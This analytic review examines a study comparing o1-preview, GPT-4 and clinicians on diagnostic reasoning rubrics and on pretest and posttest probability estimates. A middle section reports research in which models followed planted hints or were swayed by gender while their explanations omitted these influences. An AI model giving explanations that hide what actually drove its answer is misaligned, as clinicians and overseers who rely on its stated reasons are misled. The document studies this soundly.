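GPT-4 had the highest R-IDEA scores and the most responses with mistakes, while the residents had the lowest scores and the fewest responses with mistakes. Length may explain some of this, because a longer answer contains more statements that could be wrong. A resident who names a disease without giving a reason earns few points but makes no mistake in reasoning. Writing less might also be why the residents made fewer mistakes than the attendings, who have more training. The counts are too small to be sure. Each doctor wrote up to four responses, so three attendings could have written all ten of the attendings' faulty responses, and one resident could have written both of the residents' faulty responses.

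The published totals do not show whether any of GPT-4's 11 faulty responses got full marks, because 33 of its responses got less and those could include all 11. But nearly all of its responses scored at least 8, so nearly all of the faulty ones must have too. A response could therefore contain incorrect reasoning and still count as high-scoring.

The *Science* article gives no such count for o1-preview. The seven supplementary tables and four supplementary figures it refers to cover other subjects, and the preprint's methods mention only R-IDEA and cannot-miss diagnoses as outcomes for the Healer cases. If o1-preview had made mistakes as often as GPT-4, 11 of its responses would contain at least one, and at least nine of those 11 would have perfect scores. o1-preview may well have made fewer mistakes, and the team could have found out by asking the two graders to note errors as they read.

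In one *New England Journal* case conference that Brodeur and colleagues printed in the preprint, o1-preview scored 5 out of 5 even though its leading diagnosis was wrong. It named anthrax of the skin as most likely, but the patient had a different bacterial infection, *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, which the model ranked third. The answer got full marks because the scale for that task gives them to any list that contains the right diagnosis.

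### Dangerous diagnoses at triage

The team came closest to checking the content of the Healer responses when they counted cannot-miss diagnoses. They used the 2024 study's lists, which three attending physicians had verified, and looked only at the model's differential at triage. Two of the 20 cases had no cannot-miss diagnoses, so they counted across the other 18.

In the median case, o1-preview listed 92% of the cannot-miss diagnoses, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 62% to 100%. So in about a quarter of the cases, it left out more than a third of those diagnoses. It did not list a significantly higher share than GPT-4, attendings or residents.

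With so few cases, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the median was so close to the maximum that there was little room for a lead. Still, o1-preview scored higher than GPT-4 on R-IDEA without clearly covering dangerous diseases better. Brodeur and colleagues list this result among the study's limitations, as an example of where they found no robust improvement over earlier models.

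allenlimd argues that o1-preview's advantage shrinks when a measure requires focused judgment, and gives this result as an example. That is a doubtful reading, because the count has no penalty for harmless or irrelevant diagnoses and a longer list can only help. If the model had won on R-IDEA merely by listing more diseases, it should have had an advantage here too.

### Getting the whole list right

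Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) examined the content of differentials more strictly in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, published in *JAMA Network Open* about two weeks before the *Science* article. They gave 21 models, including o1 but not o1-preview, 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and ran every case three times. Each case went from the differential through testing to a final diagnosis and treatment. The models gave free-text answers, which medical students compared with the manual's multiple-choice key.

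The models failed most often on the differential, with failure rates that often exceeded 80%, and least often on the final diagnosis. Failure here means any answer that was not completely right. A model had to name every correct disease on the manual's list and none of the incorrect ones, and that makes a high failure rate easy to reach. If a question had ten options and a model judged each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole question right only about 20% of the time:

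0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

Most of the failed answers were probably partly right. The models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, and they were only about 8 percentage points less accurate on the differential than when choosing tests.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, while clinicians preserve uncertainty. The failure rate alone cannot establish this because it counts a missing disease the same as an extra one. Rao and colleagues also point out that the study had no clinicians for comparison. A single student graded each response. The team left optional reasoning settings off, so some models might have done better in normal use.

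Models that their developers had optimized for reasoning did better, averaging 0.76 on the study's combined score against 0.67 for the others. This score is lower than an ordinary average would be. The team plotted accuracy in five areas (*a* to *e*) as the corners of a pentagon and divided its area by that of a perfect pentagon, which works out as:

score = (*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) ÷ 5

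A model with 87% accuracy in all five areas would therefore score about 0.76.

The high failure rates do not contradict o1-preview's near-perfect R-IDEA scores. R-IDEA gives points for a specific, ranked list regardless of which diseases are on it, while Rao's team required exactly the right set. The same list could therefore score very well on R-IDEA and badly on the Rao team's measure.

### Length and fluency

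The best evidence that longer answers score higher comes from the study's five management cases, which use a different rubric. Ethan Goh and colleagues had used the same cases in a 2025 randomized trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources. When the team adjusted for answer length, the difference fell to 3.7 points. Each extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points.

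This does not prove that graders reward padding, because a physician who thinks of more relevant considerations will also write more. The adjustment may therefore have removed some of GPT-4's real benefit. Length also probably doesn't fully explain the results in *Science*, where o1-preview beat physicians with conventional resources by 48 points on these cases. At 0.3 points per 100 characters, o1-preview would have needed roughly 16,000 more characters per case to gain that lead from length alone. However, that rate comes from physicians' answers and might not hold for a model's.

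A long answer can also hide poor judgment about what matters. allenlimd describes a patient with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, for whom o1-preview suggested more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. Graders scored the plan as "helpful", one step below full marks, though a real patient would have had to undergo those tests and pay for them.

Fluency is harder to separate from quality, and there is less evidence on it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that text-only comparisons mistake fluency and speed for clinical competence, but this is an opinion rather than a measurement. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The laypeople rated the models about equally, while the physicians saw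 clearer differences and rated ChatGPT-5 highest for accuracy and completeness.

This small study suggests that physicians are less swayed by good prose than other readers are. It is reassuring that two physicians graded o1-preview's responses, but graders using R-IDEA don't deduct points for errors.

### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

OpenAI hid from users the intermediate text that o1-preview generates before it answers, so the graders could score only the finished answer. The justification in that answer may summarize the hidden text well, but it may also omit something that affected the answer or add reasons that didn't. Even the hidden text may be an incomplete record, because much of a model's computation never appears as words.

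The experiments below all tested models other than o1-preview, mostly on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Researchers changed a question and checked whether the model's answer changed too.

Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to list up to five reasoning steps and copy the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers then blacked out those words, one step at a time, and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

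Afolabi and colleagues interpret this as likely evidence that many of the steps were after-the-fact justifications. But removing one good reason may not change an answer if another remains. If a patient has a high troponin and ST elevation, a doctor who saw only one of these results would probably still diagnose a heart attack. Explanations that cite several such findings earn credit on R-IDEA. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

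They also report that removals tended to help more than they hurt, which is harder to accept. They compared how often removals corrected a wrong answer with how often they spoiled a right one. The models initially got only about 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrong, so the first rate is based on very few questions. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points after removals.

Their other main experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers added a hint to each question that named an incorrect option as the correct answer. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points, so the hint changed many of the answers. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' almost never did. The researchers counted mentions with an automatic search for certain phrases, which may have missed subtle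 ones, but probably not enough to change the result.

It may be reasonable for a model to trust a user who states the answer, but a faithful explanation would still mention that the user had stated it. The models did not follow every irrelevant cue, however. When the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was "B", the models wrongly chose B on later questions only 1% or 2% of the time.

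*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran a similar removal test with six models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers deleted each concept from the question in turn. The answer changed 23.3% of the time. The share ranged from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to about a third for a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model specialized for reasoning.

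Explanations for correct answers did worse on this test than explanations for incorrect ones (21% against 40%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language. A simpler possibility is that easy questions contain several clues, any one of which is enough to answer them. Chance may also play a part. When the team asked each unaltered question ten times, the models repeated their answers between 73% and 96% of the time on average. Their answers probably vary most on the questions they get wrong, and those answers can change regardless of what the researchers delete.

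Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, avoid some of these problems by rewriting a fact instead of deleting it. A second language model changes only one fact in the question, such as a patient's age. The researchers measure how much the change shifts the tested model's answers over repeated runs, and how often that model's explanations cite the fact. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so it is high when the explanations mostly cite the facts with the largest effects.

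This method can also reveal influences that a model never mentions in its explanations. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, it still preferred the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. It cited age, skills and personality in its explanations, but never gender. Matton and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave misleading accounts of which evidence had influenced their answers to medical questions.

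These results make it unsafe to assume that o1-preview's justifications were faithful, but cannot be used to estimate how often they were unfaithful. Choosing one of a few options is also quite different from writing a ranked differential. Jiang and colleagues recommend extending the removal test to free-text differentials and running it alongside a rubric, because no rubric can detect unfaithfulness from the answer alone. For a Healer-style case of tuberculosis, researchers could remove the lung cavity from the X-ray report and see whether tuberculosis moved down the list.

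### A rationale that a colleague can check

A clear rationale can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the writer reached the answer. If a note gives recent surgery and a swollen calf as reasons for diagnosing a clot in the lungs, a colleague can look for both in the chart and judge whether they support the diagnosis. The colleague can't observe another doctor's thoughts either, and a doctor who recognizes a disease at a glance, like the one who diagnosed shingles, may work out the reasons afterward.

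Some researchers deliberately assess models on this basis. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a protocol for a planned study, describes a tool that scores which steps a model writes down and how well it performs them. The tool is not meant to measure faithfulness. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, likewise starts from the idea that explanations can help physicians verify a suggested diagnosis. Cabral suggested using a model as a checkpoint to make sure doctors don't miss anything, and for that purpose a relevant reminder is useful however the model produced it.

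The argument is strongest when the reader has the full chart and enough expertise and time to judge the reasons. It is weaker when someone wants to predict how the model will handle the next patient. If the model's answer depended on a factor missing from its explanation, its stated reasons don't reliably predict what it will do when that factor changes.

Checking the stated reasons also cannot reveal whether something the model didn't mention influenced its answer. Real medical records often contain another person's opinion. In the study's emergency room experiment, for example, the triage information given to o1 and the physicians included a nurse's presumptive diagnosis. If a model adopted a diagnosis like that and justified it with findings from the chart, every reason it gave could be true. A doctor who took the model's agreement as independent confirmation would be counting the nurse's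 opinion twice.

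## Where did the clinicians' estimates and the correct probabilities come from?

Each answer in the probability task was a number, so the *Science* team could score it without graders by measuring how far it was from the correct one. Both the correct values and the clinicians' answers came from a survey by Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. Daniel Morgan also co-wrote the *Science* study, as did Arjun Manrai, who wrote the invited commentary on the survey, *Physicians, Probabilities, and Populations* (2021).

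### Who took the survey

Between June 2018 and November 2019, Morgan's team invited 723 people who worked in primary care to take a survey. The team got 585 surveys back, and 553 of them had answers to every question it needed. Those 553 were 76% of the people invited, which is a high rate. The survey was on paper and took a median of 20 minutes, and a coordinator usually waited while people filled it in. Participants had no calculators or reference works, and most of their answers were probably quick estimates from memory.

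Morgan's team recruited the 553 clinicians in seven states and Washington, D.C., by asking the leaders of group practices and residency programs for permission to approach their staff. More than half of the invitations went to Maryland and other mid-Atlantic states. Brodeur and colleagues call the clinicians "nationally representative", which means they should resemble the country's primary care clinicians in age, experience and place of work. Researchers usually get such a sample by drawing names at random from a national list instead.

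The participants had a median age of 32 and a median of three years in practice, and more than half were still residents. They could name more than one type of workplace, and of their 633 answers, 343 were academic and only 7 were rural. The 32 people who returned incomplete surveys were more likely than the rest to have over ten years in practice, so leaving them out made the final group slightly less experienced.

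"Nationally representative" is therefore wrong, but the error may not matter much for the main result. Morgan told Healio, in *Primary care providers overestimate likelihood of disease before, after certain tests* (2021), that he would expect a nationwide study to give "fairly close" results. The survey's figures partly support this, because attending physicians did about as badly as residents. Before any test, the attendings' median estimate for pneumonia was 85% and the residents' was 80%, both far too high according to the panel. Attendings came closer on some other questions, but their estimates after a positive test were never close to the reference range.

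In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) adapted the survey for 414 family physicians in Istanbul, who had been working for an average of 17 years. These doctors also overestimated the chance of disease in every scenario, so the tendency to overestimate probably extends well beyond the original sample, though its exact size among American clinicians is less certain.

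### Four patients and an abstract question

The survey described four patients:

- **Pneumonia.** A previously healthy 35-year-old woman who smokes has had five days of fatigue, a productive cough and worsening shortness of breath. Her temperature has reached 38.9°C, her heart rate is 105, and her breath sounds are reduced low on the right side. The test is a chest X-ray.
- **Breast cancer.** A 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or specific risk factors comes in for her annual visit. The test is a mammogram.
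- **Cardiac ischemia.** A 43-year-old woman has chest pain that is not typical of heart disease. She has no risk factors, and her examination and heart tracing are normal. The test is an exercise stress test.
- **Urinary tract infection.** A 65-year-old man who has come about his arthritis mentions foul-smelling urine. He has no pain or difficulty urinating, and a test strip shows a trace of blood. The test is a urine culture, which shows whether bacteria grow from the urine.

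For each patient, clinicians gave the same three estimates that the *Science* team later asked of o1-preview.

The fifth question, which didn't describe a patient, asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. In *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds*, the Lown Institute, a health policy think tank, explained the answer by counting people. Of 1,000 people tested, one has the disease and tests positive. Of the other 999, 5% also test positive, which is about 50 people. Only one of the about 51 people who test positive has the disease, so the chance is just under 2%.

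The clinicians' median estimate after a positive result was 95%. Those who gave that answer may have mistaken the test's specificity for the chance of having the disease. The median estimate after a negative result was 5%, but the correct answer is 0%, because a test with 100% sensitivity detects everyone who has the disease.

Researchers had asked doctors this question before, including in a 2014 study that Manrai led, and got the same result. The Istanbul doctors also gave a median answer of 95%.

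### How the panel set the correct answers

Only the abstract question has an exact answer. The other four questions describe invented patients, so there is no real diagnosis to check against. The reference ranges for those questions are estimates of how often people like these patients have the disease.

Morgan's team searched for the evidence after finalizing the questions. For each patient, they needed a pretest probability and the test's sensitivity and specificity. They looked first for recent, high-quality systematic reviews and meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. If the only reviews were old and important studies had appeared since, they used the reviews and the newer studies together. If there were no reviews, they took studies that recent guidelines often cite and agreed on a weighted average. A panel of physicians overseeing the survey then discussed the figures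 and settled on the answers.

These answers are better described as the considered opinion of a small group that had read the literature than as the "ground truth", the term Brodeur and colleagues use. The group included Morgan, so one member of the *Science* team had helped write the answers used to score the model.

The three ranges for each patient are related. For pneumonia, the panel put the pretest probability at 25% to 42% and the likelihood ratio of a positive X-ray at 2.57. At the lower end, the pretest odds are 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.33. Multiplying them by 2.57 gives posttest odds of about 0.86, or a probability of 46%, which matches the lower end of the panel's range after a positive X-ray. The same calculation gives the upper end. A mistake in the pretest range would therefore carry over into the other two.

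### What the clinicians answered

The table gives the median estimate of all 553 clinicians, with the panel's reference range in parentheses.

| Question | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischemia | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
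| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |
| Abstract question | given as 0.1% | 95% (2%) | 5% (0%) |

Every median estimate was too high. Morgan and colleagues describe the overestimates for the patients as 2-fold to 10-fold, but several were larger. The estimate for breast cancer before a mammogram was about 17 times the top of the reference range, although the gap was less than five percentage points. The pneumonia estimates were too high by far more percentage points but by a much smaller multiple.

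The survey also asked about treatment. After a positive X-ray, 551 of the 553 respondents would give antibiotics for pneumonia, and 401 (73%) would still give them after a negative one. After a positive stress test, 78% would treat the woman with chest pain for ischemia. After a positive culture, 71% would give antibiotics to the man with foul-smelling urine.

Morgan told Healio that overestimation "could explain much of the overtreatment and overuse of medicine". The survey makes that plausible, but an overestimate does not always lead to the wrong treatment. In the *British Journal of General Practice*, Ebell, a different Morgan and Locatelli estimated that doctors start treatment when the probability of pneumonia reaches 43.1%. The panel's range after a positive X-ray is entirely above that. By that standard, the clinicians who said 95% would have been right to prescribe antibiotics, and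 would have done so with an accurate estimate too. The decision of the 73% who would treat after a negative X-ray is harder to justify, because the panel's range of 10% to 19% is well below the threshold.

### Bacteria without symptoms

The urinary case has the weakest answer key, because the correct number depends on what counts as an infection. Many people carry bacteria in their urine without symptoms. Doctors call this asymptomatic bacteriuria, and current definitions treat it as separate from a urinary tract infection. Morgan and colleagues write that their patient fits this description, so the panel put his chance of infection at 1% or less before the culture.

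A clinician who thinks of an infection as bacteria growing in the urine would answer quite differently. A positive culture shows that bacteria are there, so 80% or 90% would be a sensible answer. The middle half of the clinicians' answers after a positive culture ranged from 30% to 95%. Clinicians who disagreed about the definition could have produced that spread even if they all understood the test. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the changing definition may explain the high pretest estimates.

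The panel's range is also a little inconsistent. If an infection requires symptoms, and this man has none, a positive culture should hardly change the probability that he has one. Yet the upper limit of 8.3% comes from multiplying the odds at a 1% probability by the culture's likelihood ratio of 9, which treats the culture as evidence of an infection that the definition has already ruled out.

The treatment answers are easier to judge than the probabilities. Guidelines advise against antibiotics for healthy, nonpregnant people with asymptomatic bacteriuria, so most of the 71% who would have prescribed them were probably wrong, whichever definition they had in mind.

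### How likely was the pneumonia?

A range of 25% to 42% may seem low for a smoker with a high fever, a productive cough and reduced breath sounds on one side. A scoring rule in Ebell (2007), *Predicting Pneumonia in Adults with Respiratory Illness*, gives an independent check. It counts five signs: a temperature above 37.8°C, a heart rate above 100, crackling sounds in the lungs, reduced breath sounds and no history of asthma. The survey's patient appears to have four, if "previously healthy" means she has no asthma.

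In a typical primary care office, where about 5% of patients with such illnesses have pneumonia, a patient with four signs has a 27% probability of having it. In an emergency department, where closer to 15% have pneumonia, the probability is 56%. The low end of the panel's range is close to 27%, and the high end is well below 56%.

The answer depends heavily on which patients she is compared with. In the studies Ebell reviews, the prevalence of pneumonia ranged from 2.6% among patients with a cough at an Army emergency department to 38% among emergency patients with respiratory illness. For the clinicians' median of 80% to be right, the starting probability would have to be about 36%. Studies have found rates that high, but not in ordinary primary care. Many of the clinicians surveyed worked in teaching hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker, and Morgan and colleagues accept that this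 may have raised their estimates.

The correct probability also depends on how pneumonia is defined. The studies behind Ebell's rule define it as a respiratory illness with a visible abnormality on the chest X-ray. By that definition, a positive X-ray would confirm the diagnosis, and 95% would be about right. The panel's range of 46% to 65% makes sense only under a definition that allows the X-ray result to be wrong. Doctors have no single test that can confirm or rule out pneumonia defined that way.

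The Istanbul study's answer key differed widely from Morgan's. Ataç and colleagues put the correct probability of pneumonia at 5% before the X-ray and 6.2% after a positive one. Their physicians' median pretest estimate of 20% was therefore a fourfold overestimate, but it would have been slightly too low by Morgan's key. The Istanbul team adapted the scenarios, so differences between the two patients may explain some of the gap.

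If the probability before the X-ray were the emergency department figure of 56%, the panel's likelihood ratios would give about 77% after a positive X-ray and 30% after a negative one, so the clinicians' medians of 95% and 50% would still be too high. In a study led by Christensen-Szalanski, doctors at an outpatient clinic also overestimated the probability of pneumonia in real patients, though they had a good sense of which symptoms mattered more. The uncertainty in the answer key matters more for somebody whose estimates are nearly right. An answer of 55% before the X-ray would be 13 points above the panel's range but almost exactly right by the emergency department figure.

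### Did the clinicians mean probability?

In October 2021 *JAMA Internal Medicine* printed two letters about the survey under the title *Uncertainty in Medicine*, one by Chaitoff and one by Patel and Goodman, with a reply from Morgan, Pineles and Korenstein. In a favorable commentary, Manrai wrote that the survey pointed "to new targets for medical education", according to Healio. Another commenter, Kellner, blamed the overestimates on less experienced physicians, but the attendings' answers make it unlikely that this was the main cause.

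Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) offer the most developed alternative in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*. They suggest the clinicians may have known roughly how likely each disease was, but answered with something closer to how ready they were to act. A doctor who is afraid of missing pneumonia might put down 95% when she thinks the real chance is about 50%, because she is nearly certain she would treat it.

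In a preprint of the article, Nixon and colleagues calculated how afraid of a missed diagnosis the clinicians would have to be:

cost ratio = odds of the clinician's answer ÷ odds of the disease

An answer of 95% has odds of 19. If the true chance is 55%, the true odds are about 1.2, and the ratio between the two is about 16. The doctor would be treating a missed pneumonia as about 16 times worse than an unnecessary course of antibiotics. Nixon's team got ratios of 15.8 for pneumonia, 16.7 for breast cancer and 21.4 for heart disease. They argue that these ratios reflect realistic attitudes. They left out the urinary case because they were concerned about the accuracy of its data.

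The formula will turn any overestimate into a ratio of how heavily doctors weigh the two mistakes, so the ratios alone are not evidence. Better support comes from an older study of how doctors weigh these mistakes in pneumonia. Nixon's team derived a ratio of 14.7 from that study, close to the 15.8 from the formula, but this is one comparison for one disease.

Morgan and colleagues instead think that many clinicians do not use probabilities at all, and quote one participant who objected that estimating them "isn't how you do medicine". They also point to familiar biases, such as ignoring how rare a disease is and giving too much weight to memorable missed diagnoses. They acknowledge that the survey described every test result as simply positive or negative. A real mammogram can be slightly or strongly suspicious, and a clinician who pictured a strongly suspicious one had good reason to give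 an estimate above the panel's range. The team did not check whether the same person would give the same answers twice.

The abstract question is the best evidence for their side. It names no disease and offers no treatment, so neither fear of missing a diagnosis nor the definition of infection could affect the answers. The median answer was still 95%, when the correct answer was 2%. At least some of the error must therefore come from how clinicians handle probabilities, even if fear of a missed diagnosis raised their estimates for the four patients. Nixon's team recommends that future surveys also ask how clinicians weigh the harms of treating and not treating, which could allow the two effects to be measured separately.

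## How close were o1-preview's probabilities to the evidence?

On nearly every question, o1-preview's estimates were closer to the panel's reference ranges than the clinicians' were, but most were still too high. The *Science* team collected 100 answers from o1-preview to each of the survey's five questions and compared them with the 553 clinicians' answers and with 100 answers per question from GPT-4.

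The GPT-4 answers came from an earlier study by four members of the team. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 21 October 2023 for *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), using a prompt that pushed it to give specific numbers. Both models ran at a temperature of 1, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Near zero, a model almost always picks the most likely next word, so it tends to repeat its answers. At 1, it picks words in proportion to the probabilities it calculates, so the same question can get a different answer each time.

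GPT-4 had smaller errors than the clinicians before a test and after a negative result. Its advantage was smaller after a positive result, when it was more accurate on two questions, about as accurate on two and less accurate on one. It solved the abstract question almost perfectly, with median answers of 2% after a positive result and 0% after a negative one, so o1-preview had almost no room to improve on it. The preprint's results table omits that question and covers only the four patients.

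### Measuring the error

The main measure is the mean absolute error:

mean absolute error = average distance between each estimate and the reference value

Calculating an estimate's error requires a single reference value, and the published errors match those calculated from the midpoint of each range. Overestimates and underestimates count equally. For pneumonia before the X-ray, the range is 25% to 42% and the midpoint is 33.5%, so an answer of 70% is off by 36.5 percentage points. An answer of 42% is off by 8.5 points even though it lies inside the range.

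Brodeur and colleagues also report the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each distance by the reference value and so becomes very large when that value is close to zero. After a negative mammogram, the midpoint for breast cancer is 0.025%. A clinician who answered 1% would be off by less than one percentage point but would have a percentage error of 3,900%. The clinicians' average error on that question was 11.3 points, or about 45,000%. For the abstract question after a negative result, the correct answer is zero, so the percentage error is infinite.

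Percentage errors can also make a small mistake look worse than a large one. In the urinary case, o1-preview's average error was 78.2 percentage points after a positive culture and 1.8 percentage points after a negative one. As percentage errors, these are about 1,900% and 3,200%.

When a disease is rare, an estimate can be off by only a small number of percentage points and still be several times too high. GPT-4's median estimate of 1.4% for breast cancer before a mammogram is only about one percentage point too high, but in a screening program for 10,000 such women, it would mean expecting 140 cancers instead of about 25.

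### The four patients

The table gives each group's median estimate, with its mean absolute error in percentage points in parentheses. The figures are from the preprint.

| Estimate | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pneumonia** | | | | |
| Before the test | 25–42% | 70% (31.6) | 72% (39.5) | 80% (47.7) |
| After a positive result | 46–65% | 94.9% (37.5) | 95% (38.5) | 95% (38.5) |
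| After a negative result | 10–19% | 28.5% (14.8) | 25% (10.7) | 50% (39.9) |
| **Breast cancer** | | | | |
| Before the test | 0.2–0.3% | 0.3% (0.2) | 1.4% (1.2) | 5% (8.5) |
| After a positive result | 3–9% | 2.8% (3.5) | 7.8% (4.4) | 50% (47.6) |
| After a negative result | under 0.05% | 0.1% (0.1) | 0.2% (0.2) | 5% (11.3) |
| **Cardiac ischemia** | | | | |
| Before the test | 1–4.4% | 5% (2.4) | 2.5% (1.3) | 10% (11.9) |
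| After a positive result | 2–11% | 10.9% (5.7) | 68.7% (56.5) | 70% (56.3) |
| After a negative result | 0.4–2.5% | 2% (1.0) | 5% (4.0) | 5% (8.6) |
| **Urinary tract infection** | | | | |
| Before the test | 0–1% | 15% (13.8) | 25.6% (26.2) | 20% (32.4) |
| After a positive result | 0–8.3% | 90% (78.2) | 90% (87.8) | 80% (62.2) |
| After a negative result | 0–0.1% | 1% (1.8) | 5% (7.3) | 5% (11.8) |

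o1-preview overestimated the probability of pneumonia, much as the clinicians did. Its median pretest estimate was 70%, which was 10 points lower than theirs but 28 points above the top of the evidence-based range. After a positive X-ray, both models and the clinicians gave about 95%.

The estimates differed more after the negative X-ray. The clinicians' median was 50%, and o1-preview's estimate was 28.5%. Ebell and colleagues put the treatment threshold at about 43%, so a doctor using it would prescribe antibiotics at the clinicians' median but not at o1-preview's estimate.

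The size of the model's pneumonia errors also depends on the answer key, which is uncertain. If the pretest probability were 56%, the emergency department figure, the correct answer after a negative X-ray would be about 30%, and o1-preview's estimate of 28.5% would be almost exactly right. Its other two pneumonia estimates would still be too high, by about 14 and 18 points.

o1-preview did best on breast cancer. After a positive mammogram, its median of 2.8% was just below the reference range, while the clinicians' was 50%. This was also its only median below a range. After a negative mammogram it gave 0.1%, which is at least twice the reference value but would hardly change what a doctor does.

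The two models differed most on the woman with chest pain. Both gave a low probability of ischemia before the stress test, but after a positive result GPT-4's median rose to 68.7%, close to the clinicians' 70%. o1-preview's rose only to 10.9%, just inside the range. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues wrote that the two models performed similarly except on this case.

Both models did worst on the man with foul-smelling urine. After a positive culture, their median estimates of the chance that he had a urinary tract infection were 90%. Rodman and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 accepted the question's description of the problem as a urinary tract infection, while some clinicians recognized that he had bacteria in his urine without symptoms. o1-preview may have made the same mistake as GPT-4, or counted any bacteria in the urine as an infection. At least a quarter of the clinicians answered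 30% or lower, which brought their average error below the models'.

### Closer, but usually outside the range

o1-preview had a smaller average error than the clinicians on 11 of the 12 estimates, and a smaller one than GPT-4 on 10. But its median was inside the reference range for only three. GPT-4's was inside for two and the clinicians' for none. So o1-preview was usually the most accurate of the three without usually being accurate by the panel's standard.

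The two ways of counting can give different results for the same answers. After a positive mammogram, GPT-4's median of 7.8% was inside the range and o1-preview's was not, yet GPT-4 had the larger average error. The middle half of GPT-4's answers lay between 7% and 7.8%, within two percentage points of the range's midpoint, so some of its other answers must have been much further from it.

Counting wins also gives a one-point lead the same weight as a fifty-point lead. The simple average of the 12 errors is 15.9 points for o1-preview, 23.1 for GPT-4 and 31.4 for the clinicians. Without the estimate for the positive stress test, o1-preview's lead over GPT-4 falls from about seven points to about three.

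o1-preview's lead over clinicians is more robust because it doesn't depend on the urinary case, which has a doubtful answer key. Without that case, o1-preview's average error falls to 10.8 points and the clinicians' to 30.0.

The comparison depends on only four patients. The 12 estimates are not independent, because anyone who starts with too high a probability will often still be too high after the test result. Even a clear win for o1-preview on all four patients would not have ruled out chance by the usual 5% standard. If o1-preview and the clinicians were equally likely to win on each patient, one or the other would win all four 12.5% of the time. The study therefore cannot establish how well o1-preview would estimate probabilities for patients in general.

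### A hundred runs and 553 people

The clinicians' answers varied far more than o1-preview's. After a negative X-ray, the middle half of the clinicians' answers ran from 30% to 80%, and the middle half of the model's ran from 20% to 34%. The two spreads measure different things, so comparing them doesn't establish that the model is more consistent than a doctor.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), on using models in place of human participants, explains the problem with a standard result from statistics, the law of total variance:

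variance of all answers = average variance within each person's answers + variance between people's average answers

Each clinician in the survey answered once, so the spread of their answers combines variation within a person and variation between people. One clinician might answer 50% today and 60% tomorrow, while another might usually answer 20% because she trained elsewhere or sees healthier patients. The 100 answers from o1-preview contain only variation within a single model.

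Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, compare repeating a prompt to asking the same participant again and again. They gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire about moral values 1,000 times. Its answers had 43 to 121 times less variance than those of people from 19 populations, even at the settings that produced the most varied answers.

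Later studies found the same pattern in newer models. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on tests of cognition, found that a model's repeated runs tended to cluster on one answer and showed only a fraction of the variation among people, even when the model's average was close to the human average. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) had models answer an attitude survey as if they were particular Europeans. GPT-5-mini's variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among real people that remained after accounting for the descriptions given to the model.

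None of these studies collected estimates of medical probabilities, but the same reasoning applies to those estimates. To compare consistency fairly, researchers would need to ask the same clinicians the same questions more than once, with enough time in between for them to forget their answers. They could then compare each clinician's variation with the model's.

A narrow spread can also lower the mean absolute error, even when the average answer is the same. If the correct answer is 10%, a model that always answers 20% has an average error of 10 points. If half of a group of clinicians answer 5% and the other half 35%, their average answer is also 20%, but their average error is 15 points. Similarly, for ischemia after a negative stress test, GPT-4 and the clinicians had the same median answer, 5%, but the clinicians' average error was more than twice as large.

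Rodman and colleagues recognized this effect. Before the urine culture, GPT-4's median estimate was further from the reference range than the clinicians' median, but its average error was smaller. They thought this was probably because GPT-4's estimates varied less.

The difference in spread cannot explain most of o1-preview's advantage. Comparing medians removes much of the influence of spread, and o1-preview's median was also closer to the midpoint than the clinicians' on 11 of the 12 estimates. The exception was again the positive urine culture. The difference in spread may still have made some of the model's leads look larger.

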